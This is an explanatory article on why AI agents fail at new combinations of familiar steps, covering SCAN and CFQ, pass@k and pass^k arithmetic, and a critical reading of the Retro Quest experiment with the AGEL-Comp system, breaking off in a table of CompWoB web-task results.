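# Why AI agents fail on new combinations of familiar steps, and what first-try success shows that eventual success hides

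## What is compositional generalisation in an agent, and how is a first try scored?

Compositional generalisation is the ability to succeed at new combinations of parts after mastering each part separately. For example, someone who can boil rice and fry an egg can make both for one meal without another lesson. Researchers have disputed since the 1980s whether artificial neural networks have this ability. In recent years the dispute has extended to agents, which are language models that act in an environment over many steps, seeing the result of each action before choosing the next. An agent often completes a task after several failed attempts, then fails its first try at a new task that contains only steps it can already do. The meaning of such a failure depends on what counts as a first try and on arithmetic about retries that is easy to get wrong.

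In an invented example, an agent plays a text game. It can open a chest by finding the key, walking to the chest and turning the key. It can also cross a river by finding the raft, pushing off and stepping out on the far bank. It has done each task alone hundreds of times, and has occasionally opened a chest and then crossed a river. In the new task, the chest is on the far bank and the key is on the near one. Every step is familiar, but the order is new, because the agent must pick up the key before it crosses, when no chest is in sight.

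A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, supplies its tools, its memory and the text it sees at each step, and turns an output such as "take key" into a move in the game. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. For example, if the harness drops old text after ten steps, the line that mentioned the key may be gone by the time the chest comes into view, and the same model might pass in a harness that keeps more text.

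*Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent operating web pages in a loop. At step $t$ the agent has the instruction, its prompt, the current state $s_t$ of the page and the list of its earlier actions. It uses these to pick an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to the next state, $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$. The run stops at a terminal state or at the step limit. It scores 1 if the result satisfies the instruction and 0 if not, regardless of what the agent says it has done.

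### From sentences to actions

The idea of compositional generalisation comes from an argument about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that no native speaker knows how to say in English that John loves the girl without also knowing how to say that the girl loves John. Someone memorising a phrase book, by contrast, could learn any one entry and none of the others. They argued that speakers can say both sentences because sentences have parts and the mind represents those parts. Nothing about a neural network that merely associates inputs with outputs would lead us to expect the same pattern.

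Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the argument into a test called SCAN, which pairs 20,910 short commands such as "jump left" with the action sequences they stand for. Their best recurrent network (a design older than today's language models) got 99.8% right on a randomly held-out fifth of the commands. When the training data included "jump" only by itself, but other verbs in combinations such as "run twice" and "walk twice", the best network got 1.2% of the combined "jump" commands right. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, generalised the method with CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions that a network must translate into database queries. They kept the frequency of individual rules (atoms) nearly equal in training and test, and made the combinations of rules (compounds) as different as they could. Three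 network designs scored 97% to 99% on random splits and 15% to 19% when the combinations differed in this way.

The scores are dated, since these were small networks that learned from one narrow data set, but testing the same parts in new combinations is still the standard design. Its weakness is that "same parts" doesn't specify the contexts in which the learner practised them. In a second version of SCAN's "jump" experiment, training showed the command "turn left" only in isolation, and the best network reached 90.3%. It had practised both commands thoroughly. Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the fact that the action of turning left also occurs inside many other training commands ("walk left" begins with it), so the network had already seen that action combined with others. Adding 32 combined "jump" commands to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining ones to 88.4%.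 Two learners can therefore both have "mastered" a part and still differ greatly in how prepared they are to use it in a new combination. For the agent with the chest, it would help to know whether it had ever carried a key any distance before using it.

Networks also struggle when a new command only rearranges words they have already seen in combination. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts a follow-up to SCAN in which only familiar words changed places, to form commands like "jump around right". The networks behaved considerably more systematically there, but the experimenters still concluded that the models did not learn compositionally. Length might also explain the failures. In SCAN, the best result on commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training was 20.8%. But in CFQ, Keysers and colleagues found that the difference in compounds tracked accuracy far more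 closely ($R^2$ between 0.81 and 0.88) than the difference in length did (0.11 to 0.22).

These are all facts about behaviour, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) imagine minds whose language has exactly four sentences. A list of the four would produce flawless behaviour, but it wouldn't explain why every such mind has all four and never three. In 2023, SCAN's creators responded to the wider challenge with a training method that exposes a network to many small artificial languages in turn. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the resulting model struggled with rules only slightly outside its training data and behaved unsystematically even on many problems within it. Woydt and Wüst (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. Experiments with agents mostly don't address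 what explains the behaviour. They measure how often an agent succeeds on new combinations, and an agent with general rules could have the same success rate as one with a very long list.

In the SCAN test, a network writes out a sequence of symbols for actions but doesn't perform them. A program compares the sequence with the answer key, and one wrong symbol makes the whole answer wrong. Furuta and colleagues studied the same question in tasks where the model has to act. They combined two to eight simple web tasks, such as ticking boxes, entering a password or closing a window, by joining their instructions with "and then". Acting makes the problem harder because early steps change the conditions for later ones. An agent that lets the raft drift away can't finish the task, however well it opens chests. But acting also makes the problem easier because the agent sees the results of its steps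 and can sometimes correct mistakes. For example, it can reach the far bank, notice that it has no key, and row back.

The environment can also contain a hidden cause, a fact that defeats the obvious plan and that an agent can learn only by acting. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tasks for robot arms, includes a lock that opens only when the key turns counterclockwise, the opposite of the usual direction, and the camera image does not show this. SCAN has no hidden causes, because its training data contain everything a network needs to answer correctly. A wrong answer in SCAN is therefore fairly direct evidence that the network failed to combine the parts, whereas an agent's run may also fail because of a hidden cause.

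### Clean success, first-try success, eventual success

An attempt is one run at a task, from its starting state until the agent succeeds, fails or uses up its allowed steps. Here are four possible outcomes for the agent with the chest if it can make up to three attempts.

| Run | What happens | Clean success | First-try success | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Takes the key, crosses, opens the chest | yes | yes | yes |
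| B | Crosses without the key, rows back for it, opens the chest | no | yes | yes |
| C | Crosses without the key and loses the raft; after a reset, takes the key first and opens the chest | no | no | yes |
| D | Loses the raft in all three attempts | no | no | no |

First-try success is success on the first attempt, even if the agent repaired mistakes along the way. Clean success is first-try success with no mistakes that needed repair. Eventual success is success on at least one attempt within a stated budget, and a figure for it means little without that budget. If 100 agents try the task and 20 fare like A, 30 like B, 25 like C and 25 like D, first-try success is 50%, clean success is 20%, and eventual success within three attempts is 75%.

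Published "first try" figures do not all measure the same thing. *AGEL-Comp* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026), which tested agents in a role-playing game named Retro Quest, describes its first-try success rate as a measure of the ability to produce a correct plan without trial and error. Run B fails that standard. Xie and colleagues count any success before the first reset, so run B passes. They also report clean runs separately, which matters because most first-attempt successes of their two best agents contained a repaired mistake. In the example of the 100 agents, the stricter convention gives 20% and the looser one 50% for identical behaviour. Even the strict convention differs slightly from clean success, because a robot may have the right plan from the start and still fumble a grasp.

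How much an agent can repair within a first try also depends on the environment. In LEAF, an attempt continues until the agent declares that it has finished or runs out of steps, so dropping an object doesn't end the attempt. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on web forms and in a simulated online shop, and ends an attempt at terminal success, terminal failure or the step limit. If the shop treats a wrong purchase as final, the agent cannot repair it, so the same habit of checking and correcting would raise first-try success in the robot tasks but not in the shop.

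An agent that fails a task can be given another try in two ways. In a memory-free retry, a fresh agent starts the task again with no information from the failed attempt. It may avoid the same mistake because a language model's outputs vary from run to run. In a retry with retained history, the agent can see a record of its earlier attempts. LEAF keeps the entire session, including the agent's messages, the images it viewed, the verdict on each attempt and its working files, while some of the methods in VRL-Bench keep only written lessons. Experimenters also differ in what they restore. Xie and colleagues mostly restore the same scene with the same hidden cause, but in six of their forty tasks the agent continues from the state its earlier attempt left behind. Bai and colleagues reset the shop with the same goal but give the agent a new instance of the same type of web form, so a remembered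 answer may no longer be correct.

Sample efficiency, finally, is how little interaction with the environment an agent needs to reach a given level of success.

### The arithmetic of retries and of parts

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and suppose the attempts are independent, which is a reasonable first assumption for memory-free retries. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. It follows that

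$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{success every time}) = p^k.$$

These quantities are usually called pass@k and pass^k. They are equal when $k=1$ and diverge quickly as $k$ grows. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (pass^3). The same agent has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3).

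Anthropic also uses the phrase "on its first try" to explain pass@1. Evaluators normally compute pass@1 from many attempts at each task, but the phrase is still accurate if the agent keeps nothing between attempts, because every attempt is then a first attempt. If the agent keeps its history, only the earliest attempt counts as a first try.

Similarly, if a task has $n$ parts, the agent completes each with probability $q$, and failures are independent, then it should complete the whole task with probability $q^n$. If it succeeds 90% of the time on the chest and 90% on the river, it should succeed on the two together 81% of the time. With eight such parts, the expected rate is 43%. An agent that falls from 90% on single parts to 81% on pairs has therefore shown no sign of trouble combining them, because multiplication accounts for the whole drop.

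Real failures are often not independent. An agent that is careless in one part of a run may be careless throughout, so failures cluster in the same runs and the success rate for the whole task is higher than $q^n$. Whether or not failures are independent, if each of two parts still fails in at most 10% of runs when it appears inside the combination, the combination fails in at most 20% of runs. A success rate clearly below 80% on the chest-and-river task would therefore mean that at least one part had become less reliable inside the combination, but it would not show why. This limit is less useful for longer tasks. With eight parts that each succeed in 90% of runs, the success rate could still be as low as 20%.

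Retries can hide nearly all of this. The agent that succeeds at the eight-part task on 43% of attempts will succeed at least once in three attempts 82% of the time, and at least once in ten attempts 99.6% of the time. With ten attempts allowed, its eventual success rate is almost the same as that of an agent that faces only two parts.

In practice nobody knows $p$, and evaluators have to estimate these quantities from a limited number of recorded attempts. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. Record $N$ attempts at a task, with $N$ at least as large as $k$, and count the successes, $c$. Then work out what share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts contains at least one success:

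$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

The benchmark score is the average of this estimate over all tasks. With ten attempts and three successes, there are 120 ways to pick a group of three, and 35 of them contain only failures, so the estimate for $k=3$ is 71%. Putting the observed success rate of 30% straight into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 66%. Chen and colleagues warn against this shortcut because it is biased, and the simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirm the bias. *The Retry Tax* (2026) explains that the shortcut is too low on average because the curve $1-(1-p)^k$ is concave, meaning that it flattens out as $p$ rises. An observed rate that is too low by chance therefore lowers the result more than one that is too high by the same amount raises it.

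If an agent never succeeds, its estimated probability of success is zero for every $k$, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) stresses that the true probability need not be zero. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of success per attempt will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. If it still hasn't succeeded after about a hundred attempts, Anthropic advises suspecting the test before the agent. With the strongest models, this result most often means that the task is broken, for instance because its checker looks for a file at a location that the instructions never mention.

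The method is also valid only if the attempts are independent, an assumption that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states explicitly. Retaining history between attempts deliberately makes later ones depend on earlier ones. Their order then matters, and picking groups of $k$ from the record does not preserve it. *The Retry Tax* concludes that retries that use feedback should be evaluated in chronological order or with a model of the sequence. The simplest approach is to run the attempts one after another and count how many tasks the agent has solved by the third.

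Temperature is a setting that controls how much a model's outputs vary. In the Codex paper, the best temperature for one of the smaller models was 0.2 when only one sample counted and 0.8 when one success in a hundred samples was enough. More variety makes any single try less likely to succeed, but it can raise the chance that at least one of many does. An agent tuned for eventual success may look worse on the first try for that reason alone.

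### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The formula for retries applies to one task with one value of $p$. Benchmarks contain many tasks, and reports usually give the average $p$ across them. Putting that average into the formula overstates what retries achieve, often by a lot.

Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are easy, with $p = 0.9$, and half are hard, with $p = 0.1$. The average is 0.5, and if every task had that value, three memory-free attempts would solve $1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$ of them. With the easy and hard tasks, three attempts solve only 63.5% overall (99.9% of the easy tasks and 27.1% of the hard ones), because most retries on the easy tasks are unnecessary and most on the hard tasks fail. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function is never greater than the function of the average. The function $p^k$ is convex, so success on every attempt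 is more common than a calculation from the average $p$ would predict. In this example, the agent succeeds three times in a row on 36.5% of tasks, compared with 12.5% if every task had $p = 0.5$.

Codex, for example, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with a single sample each. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved practically all of them with a hundred samples each, but it solved 70.2%. Chen and colleagues print three of the problems with their single-sample success rates, which are 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At a rate of 0.005, a hundred samples have only about a 39% chance of including at least one success.

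When problems differ in difficulty, the ranking of two agents can reverse as they are given more attempts. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) compares two imaginary models on three problems. The first has success rates of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second has 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. On a single attempt, the first model averages 53% and the second 13%. With twenty attempts per problem, the first averages 67% and the second 84%, because twenty attempts are usually enough for the second model to solve any of the three problems, while the first still almost never solves one of them.

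*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, has recorded counts that show the same thing. Three models each made eight attempts at 25 tasks in one of its settings:

| Model | Tasks never solved | Solved one to seven times | Solved all eight times | At least one success in eight | Success all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 5 | 19 | 1 | 80% | 4% |
| Gemini | 6 | 19 | 0 | 76% | 0% |
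| Opus | 8 | 11 | 6 | 68% | 24% |

Opus has the lowest eventual success and the highest consistency. The 12-point gap between Opus and Grok in the fifth column amounts to only three of the 25 tasks, so the order there is uncertain. The evidence that the tasks vary in difficulty is stronger. Opus succeeded twice in a row 33% of the time. If its tasks were all equally hard, that would imply a 57% success rate per attempt. At that rate, Opus would be expected to succeed at least once in eight attempts on 99.9% of tasks, and in all eight on 1%. The observed figures were 68% and 24%, respectively.

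Success rates can fall on later attempts even if the agent hasn't changed, because the tasks left to retry are mostly hard ones. In the invented benchmark with the easy and the hard half, agents succeed on 50% of first attempts. Only the failed tasks get a second attempt, and nine in ten of those are hard, so the success rate falls to 18% on second attempts and 11% on third attempts. Comparing an agent with the naive forecast can also hide a benefit from memory. Suppose an agent that remembers its failures solves 70% of these tasks within three attempts. That is below the naive forecast of 87.5%, but above the 63.5% that retries without memory would have solved.

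## What did the Retro Quest experiment find when it scored first tries separately?

In a paper published in April 2026, Shahid and Rothe scored agents' first tries separately from their eventual success. A plain agent running on the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro eventually completed 83% of its quests in a role-playing game, but only 3.3% on the first try. Their own system, AGEL-Comp, used the same model and completed 67% on the first try and 100% eventually. They conclude that agents relying on a language model alone "lack the grounded, systematic understanding needed for robust interaction". The difference in first-try success is much too large to be luck. It is less clear that the plain agent failed because it couldn't combine familiar steps, since it may also have lacked knowledge of the game or a memory of earlier quests.

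The game, Retro Quest, shows a small world from above, with goblins, farmers and sheep. The agent receives the picture and a list of nearby characters and objects with their states. It can move, attack, talk, pick things up and use them. Each agent played ten quests in one continuous session, and the later quests included deliberately ambiguous situations. Shahid and Rothe ran each agent's session three times with different random seeds, giving 30 runs per agent. A run is one quest in one session and may contain several attempts.

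The Retro Quest experiment tested four language models that can read images: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-VL-7B and LLaVA 1.6. All four date from 2024 or 2025, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. Comparing agents that share a model is more useful. The plain agent follows a common design called ReAct, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions.

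| Model | Agent | First-try success | Eventual success | Iterations per quest | Interactions per quest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain | 6.7% | 86.7% | 18.9 | 147 |
| GPT-4o | AGEL-Comp | 66.7% | 100% | 11.4 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Plain | 3.3% | 83.3% | 17.7 | 159 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AGEL-Comp | 66.7% | 100% | 10.8 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | Plain | 3.3% | 66.7% | 20.4 | 243 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | AGEL-Comp | 56.7% | 100% | 15.1 | 40 |
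| LLaVA 1.6 | Plain | 0% | 63.3% | 23.0 | 258 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | AGEL-Comp | 50.0% | 100% | 17.2 | 42 |

Each model's percentages are out of 30 runs, so Gemini's 3.3% is one success. Across all four models, the plain agent succeeded on the first try in 4 of 120 runs (3.3%) and AGEL-Comp in 72 (60%). The gap in eventual success is much smaller, with 90 runs for the plain agent and all 120 for AGEL-Comp. Someone who saw only that GPT-4o's eventual success rose from 87% to 100% with AGEL-Comp would miss its tenfold improvement on first tries.

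The eventual success figures need some caution because Shahid and Rothe define quest success as the proportion of quests completed but don't state how many attempts were allowed. They also count crashes as failures, so some of the plain agent's 30 unfinished runs may be due to software faults.

### How AGEL-Comp turns a mistake into a rule

AGEL-Comp is a neuro-symbolic system, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. A language model still proposes what to do next, but the system also keeps a set of rules about how the game works, which Shahid and Rothe call a causal program graph. One link in this graph can join several conditions to an effect. In the chest example, "has the key" and "is at the chest" could together lead to "can open the chest".

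The agent starts learning when one of its predictions is wrong. In the paper's example, the agent reaches for a coin beside a fire. Its rules predict that it will gain a coin and that nothing else will happen, but it also loses health.

The system then searches its experience for a nearly identical case that ended differently, to work out what caused the damage. Shahid and Rothe call this minimal contrastive search. If the agent once picked up a similar coin with no fire nearby and was unharmed, the system treats the fire as the likely cause because it is the obvious difference between the two cases.

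The next step is to generalise. The system has one positive example, that fire causes damage, and a small set of negative examples, such as the harmless coin. It passes them to an engine for inductive logic programming, a method that searches for general rules consistent with given examples. The result is a Horn clause, which is a rule with any number of conditions and a single conclusion. In this case it might be

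$$\text{damage}(A) \leftarrow \text{touches}(A,X) \wedge \text{fire}(X),$$

which means that $A$ takes damage if it touches something that is a fire. The rule doesn't mention coins. It therefore also covers a pumpkin beside a fire, even if the agent has never seen the two together, and this is how one mistake can help with a new combination.

Before the agent acts again, the language model proposes several sub-goals, and a neural theorem prover checks them against the rules. This prover is a neural network that works out what follows from a set of logical statements. If a plan would take the agent through the fire, the prover rejects it and the language model has to suggest another, such as walking round, so the agent avoids a second burn.

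Learning from a single comparison is fast, but it can go wrong. If a goblin also stood beside the second coin, the two cases would differ in two ways, and the fire might not be the cause. A single burn also doesn't show how far from the fire is safe. The system can retract a rule that turns out to be wrong, and Shahid and Rothe report that it did so during their runs with GPT-4o.

Other agents use similar methods. *OntoAct* (2026) describes an earlier system, WALL-E, that compares a language model's predictions with what then happens and learns rules, written as code, from the mismatches. Those rules can veto actions, much like AGEL-Comp's checker. Another system, IfR, learns rules from experience and writes them in ordinary language. Either system would have been a more demanding comparison for AGEL-Comp than an agent without stored rules.

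### The system without its checker or its rule learner

Shahid and Rothe also tested AGEL-Comp with one component removed at a time. Without the checker, the system still learned rules, but it carried out whatever plan the language model preferred. Without the rule learner, it still checked plans, but against a fixed set of rules that the experimenters had loaded in advance. These are the averages over the four models:

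| Agent | First-try success | Eventual success | Iterations per quest | Interactions per quest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 3.3% | 75.0% | 20.0 | 202 |
| AGEL-Comp without the rule learner | 8.3% | 76.7% | 19.2 | 193 |
| AGEL-Comp without the checker | 22.5% | 91.7% | 15.4 | 94 |
| Full AGEL-Comp | 60.0% | 100% | 13.6 | 33 |

A checker with fixed rules raised first-try success only from 4 runs in 120 to 10, a difference that could be chance, and left eventual success nearly unchanged. Shahid and Rothe explain that a plan can be consistent with the rules and still fail if the rules are incomplete or wrong.

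Learned rules helped even without the checker, though the agent often had to make a mistake first and learn from it. The value of scoring first tries separately is clearest in the GPT-4o runs. The full system and the version without the checker both eventually completed all 30 runs, but the first-try success rate was 67% with the checker and 23% without it.

Shahid and Rothe describe the two components as synergistic, but whether they are depends on how one combines their effects. The rule learner alone raises the plain agent's first-try success rate by about 19 percentage points, and the checker alone raises it by 5. Adding these gains to the plain agent's 3.3% predicts 27.5% for the full system, far below the observed 60%. Expressed as factors, the same gains are 6.75 for the rule learner and 2.5 for the checker, and multiplying 3.3% by both predicts 56%, close to the observed rate. These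 factors are uncertain because the plain agent succeeded on only four first tries. The finding that neither component came near 60% without the other is more secure.

The ablation without the rule learner also suggests that extra proposals help little unless the rules that filter them are good. AGEL-Comp's checker lets the language model propose several plans before the agent commits to one, which might by itself explain the advantage on first tries. But the ablated version, which used fixed rules, had the same checker and reached only 8.3%.

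### Did the plain agent learn from its failures or just try again?

In 86 of its 120 runs, the plain agent failed on the first try and succeeded later. Shahid and Rothe attribute the later successes to trial and error, which could mean the agent learned from what went wrong or kept trying until a plan happened to work.

Gemini's numbers are only weak evidence of learning, because its first-try success rate of 3.3% comes from one success in 30 runs. At that rate, the formula for independent retries gives about 53 attempts to reach an eventual success rate of 83%. That is a lot for a quest in a simple game, which would suggest learning. But the 95% confidence interval for the first-try rate runs from roughly 0.1% to 17%, and at 17% about ten independent attempts would be enough.

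Pooling the four models narrows the interval to between 0.9% and 8.3%. At the upper end, Gemini would need 21 attempts. This calculation assumes that the models are equally good on first tries and that all 120 runs are independent, but the runs repeat the same ten quests, so the real uncertainty is larger. Unequal difficulty raises the number of attempts needed, so an agent with an average success rate of 17% would need more than ten attempts to complete 83% of a mixed set of quests.

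Telling learning from luck requires knowing how many attempts the plain agent made. Shahid and Rothe report iterations, which they define circularly as the number of iterations the system takes to succeed in a quest. This definition leaves unclear whether an iteration is a whole attempt or one round of planning and acting.

An iteration is more likely to be a round of planning than an attempt at the quest. With Gemini, the full system succeeded on the first try in two thirds of its runs. If iterations were attempts, those runs would have taken one each, and the remaining third would have needed about 30 each to produce the average of 10.8. That would be surprising for a system that, according to Shahid and Rothe, learns from a single failure. An iteration of the full system also contains only about two interactions with the game, which seems too few for a complete attempt. The plain agent's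 figure of 17.7 iterations with Gemini therefore probably doesn't measure how many times it started again.

If each iteration did count as an attempt, though, the agent had about 18 tries per quest, and it would reach 83% by independent retries if each try had just under a 10% chance of success. An agent with that success rate would succeed on at most one of 30 first tries about a fifth of the time, so independent retries remain a possible explanation on this reading too.

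Shahid and Rothe write that the agent without the rule learner simply repeats a logically valid plan that is factually wrong. It can't have done so every time, because it succeeded on the first try in 10 runs and later in another 82. Its rules stayed the same, so something else changed between its failures and its successes. Perhaps the language model's input included a record of the failure, which changed its next plan, or perhaps its output merely varied. The paper's measure of how quickly an agent finds the right rule after a failure applies only to AGEL-Comp, so there is no corresponding figure for this agent.

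### What a failed first try means in Retro Quest

Shahid and Rothe's definition of first-try success excludes trial and error. If they applied it strictly, the plain agent's score would measure clean success. Some of the 86 late successes might then be repairs within a first attempt, and the arithmetic of retries would not apply to those.

A strict standard would also treat the two agents unequally. When the full system produces a bad plan, its checker can reject the plan before the agent acts, so it doesn't lower the score. The plain agent can find out that a plan is bad only by acting on it. A low score for the plain agent may therefore reflect the lack of any chance to review its plans as much as an inability to form good ones. Still, avoiding mistakes in the game is a real advantage, especially when they have serious consequences.

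The plain agent also did badly on easy quests. The ten quests span five levels of difficulty, so at least one is at the easiest level, and the four models together made 12 first tries at it. Even if all four of the plain agent's first-try successes came from that quest, it failed eight of the 12. If each level has two quests, it failed at least 20 of 24 first tries at the easiest level. Trouble with new combinations should show up mainly where the combinations are demanding, so failure on nearly everything suggests a more general problem as well, such as unfamiliar controls or trouble reading the scene.

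To show that combining steps was the problem, the experiment would need to test each step separately. For example, it could test whether the agent can reliably pick up a coin, avoid a fire or talk to a farmer when that is its only task. None of the six measures in the paper records this. GPT-4o's plain agent completed 87% of its quests, so it could evidently carry out most of the necessary steps at some point, but it may have learned to do so only during the quest itself.

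Some quests are also designed to test more than combination. Later ones contain ambiguous situations, and one of Shahid and Rothe's hypotheses refers to new tasks that require new knowledge. If nothing in the scene indicates that an object is harmful, even an agent that combines known steps perfectly will touch it. A system that learns rules from experience should do better once it has encountered this hidden cause of harm. AGEL-Comp's result is good evidence that it acquires and uses such knowledge, but a plain agent's failure at the same point is weak evidence about its ability to combine what it already knows.

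### The reported collapse on the hardest quests

Shahid and Rothe write that on the two hardest levels, the plain agent and the version without the rule learner both fell to 0% success, while the full system stayed at 100%. If "success" means eventual success, this contradicts their own totals.

Each of the two hardest levels must contain at least one quest, and each agent played every quest three times. An agent that failed completely on both levels would therefore have failed at least six of its 30 runs and scored at most 80% overall. But the plain agent scored 86.7% with GPT-4o and 83.3% with Gemini, which correspond to four and five failures. If the ten quests are divided evenly among the five levels, the contradiction is larger, because the two hardest levels would account for 12 runs and the maximum score would be 60%. Even the weakest plain agent, which used LLaVA, scored 63.3%.

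The claim refers to a chart captioned "Performance degradation from easy to hard quests". The caption doesn't name the measure, and Shahid and Rothe cite the chart when discussing both eventual and first-try success. If the chart shows first-try success, the numbers are compatible with the claim, because the plain agent had only four first-try successes and all of them could have come from easier quests.

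If that reading is right, the full AGEL-Comp system succeeded on the first try in every run at the two hardest levels, and all 48 of its first-try failures occurred on easier quests. This would be strange if only difficulty mattered. It would make sense if the harder quests came later in the session and the system had learned the rules it used from the earlier ones. First-try success for each quest in order would show whether this happened. Until that is clear, the 0% figure should not count as evidence about eventual success.

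### Rules from earlier quests, and the missing memory baseline

Whichever measure the chart shows, the continuous session affects what AGEL-Comp's first tries mean. If the system learns about fire in the third quest and meets another fire in the seventh, its first attempt at the seventh isn't zero-shot in the usual sense of working without earlier examples, because the system has already learned the crucial fact in the same game. Shahid and Rothe nevertheless present first-try success as a measure of zero-shot generalisation.

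An agent can reasonably carry knowledge from one quest to the next, since it has to master the parts somewhere. But the comparison changes two things at once, because AGEL-Comp has both a lasting record of what it has learned and a logical method for using it. Shahid and Rothe say only that the plain agent has no persistent, explicit model of the world, so it is unclear how much of the session that agent could still see. The experiment did not include a plain agent that writes down lessons in ordinary text after each quest and reads them before the next.

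Such agents have existed since at least 2023. *CLIN* (Majumder, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2023) gave an agent a lasting memory of short causal statements, such as "opening the fridge is necessary to get the apple juice". After each attempt, a language model updates the list, records actions that did not contribute, and uses "may" or "should" to show how certain each lesson is. These statements serve much the same purpose as AGEL-Comp's rules, but no theorem prover enforces them.

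Majumder and colleagues tested the agent in ScienceWorld, a text game with tasks such as boiling water and growing plants. Memory from earlier tasks raised its first-attempt score by 13 points on new tasks and by 4 points on familiar tasks in new surroundings. ScienceWorld gives partial credit, so these gains aren't directly comparable with the 57-point difference in first-try success between AGEL-Comp and the plain agent. But they show that text memory can improve first attempts without a logic engine.

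More recent results are mixed and depend heavily on the form of the memory. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) compares several kinds of text memory on 134 household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. A 14-billion-parameter version of the model Qwen succeeded on 72.4% of tasks without any retrieved memory, 20.1% with complete records of earlier runs and 74.6% with short scripts. The 72-billion-parameter version was less affected, succeeding on 87.3% without memory, 69.4% with complete records and 90.3% with scripts. The paper's own method, which adapts memories to the current task, reached 81.3% with the smaller model and 93.3% with the larger one, but its advantage over no memory was statistically significant only for the larger model.

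On StreamBench, a test in which agents work through series of related database and programming tasks, *From Player to Master* (2026) reports only marginal gains from keeping the full history. Prompting a language model to maintain a memory, without training it, gave no improvement. A model trained by reinforcement learning to write useful memories did best. In one of the paper's game experiments, the average score was −1.36 without memory, 1.04 with a trained memory in free text and 2.03 with a trained memory in three fixed tiers. The fixed tiers without training scored only −0.23. The tiers and the training both contributed, since the score was lower with only one of them.

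A plain agent with notes might therefore have come close to AGEL-Comp in Retro Quest, or it might have done worse than an agent with no notes. The most direct test would be to give the plain agent AGEL-Comp's learned rules, written out in English. If its first-try success rose to around 60%, the content of the rules would explain the advantage. If it stayed around 22%, like the version without the checker, the advantage would come mainly from enforcing the rules. Clearing AGEL-Comp's rules before each quest would show how much of its 60% depends on earlier quests in the session.

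The materials for such tests may already exist. Shahid and Rothe say that they preregistered their protocol on the Open Science Framework, and that the game, the system's code and the experiment scripts are on GitHub. Their paper is in the proceedings of IntelliSys 2026, a conference in Amsterdam. As of July 2026, the publication list on Rothe's University of Duisburg-Essen page (*Prof. Dr. Hannes Rothe*) included no follow-up or replication of the Retro Quest experiment.

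Another 2026 paper by the same pair, *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, examines a related question with a different kind of system. A network trained only to connect symbols with what it perceives failed to generalise to new entities, relations and combinations of rules, while one also trained in multi-step reasoning did well on all of these. As in the Retro Quest ablations, good knowledge of the parts was not enough without a way to reason with it. But the study involved no language-model agent and no retries, so it can't show why the plain agent failed its first tries.

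## How far does success fall as more familiar parts are combined?

Shahid and Rothe did not report how well their agents handled each step of a quest separately, so we can't tell from their results how much reliability falls when steps are combined. Furuta and colleagues had compared simple and combined tasks in 2023 using CompWoB, a set of 50 web tasks built from simpler ones. Agents that completed 94.0% of the simple tasks completed only 24.9% of the combinations. Newer models have also done much worse on combined tasks in later tests, but in several of those tests the combined tasks are longer or harder in ways that have little to do with the number of parts.

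### Fifty web tasks built from simpler ones

CompWoB takes its parts from MiniWoB, an older collection of small simulated web pages, each with one task. Furuta and colleagues rated 65 of these tasks by how often existing agents completed them, and chose mainly from the easy group, where tasks had average success rates of at least 80%. Thirty of the 50 combinations have two parts, ten have three, and five have between four and eight. The other five involve a change of page, for example from a login form to an inbox. An agent has to complete every part to succeed.

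The experiment compared two kinds of agent, neither of which had seen a combination before. Prompted agents used GPT-3.5 with worked examples of the simple tasks in the prompt. Finetuned agents used much smaller models trained on hundreds of thousands of demonstrations of the simple tasks. The table also includes RCI, a prompted agent that uses the stronger GPT-4 and criticises and revises its own plans. The last two columns are forecasts, calculated by giving every part the agent's average success rate on simple tasks and multiplying those rates together.

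| Agents | Simple tasks | Combined tasks | Combined, reversed instructions | Forecast for two parts | Forecast for eight parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, GPT-3.5 (average) | 94.0% | 24.9% | 18.0% | 88% | 61% |
| Finetuned (average) | 85.4% | 54.8% | 31.0% | 73% | 28% |
| RCI, GPT-4 | 94.0% | 56.0% | 43.5% | 88% | 61% |

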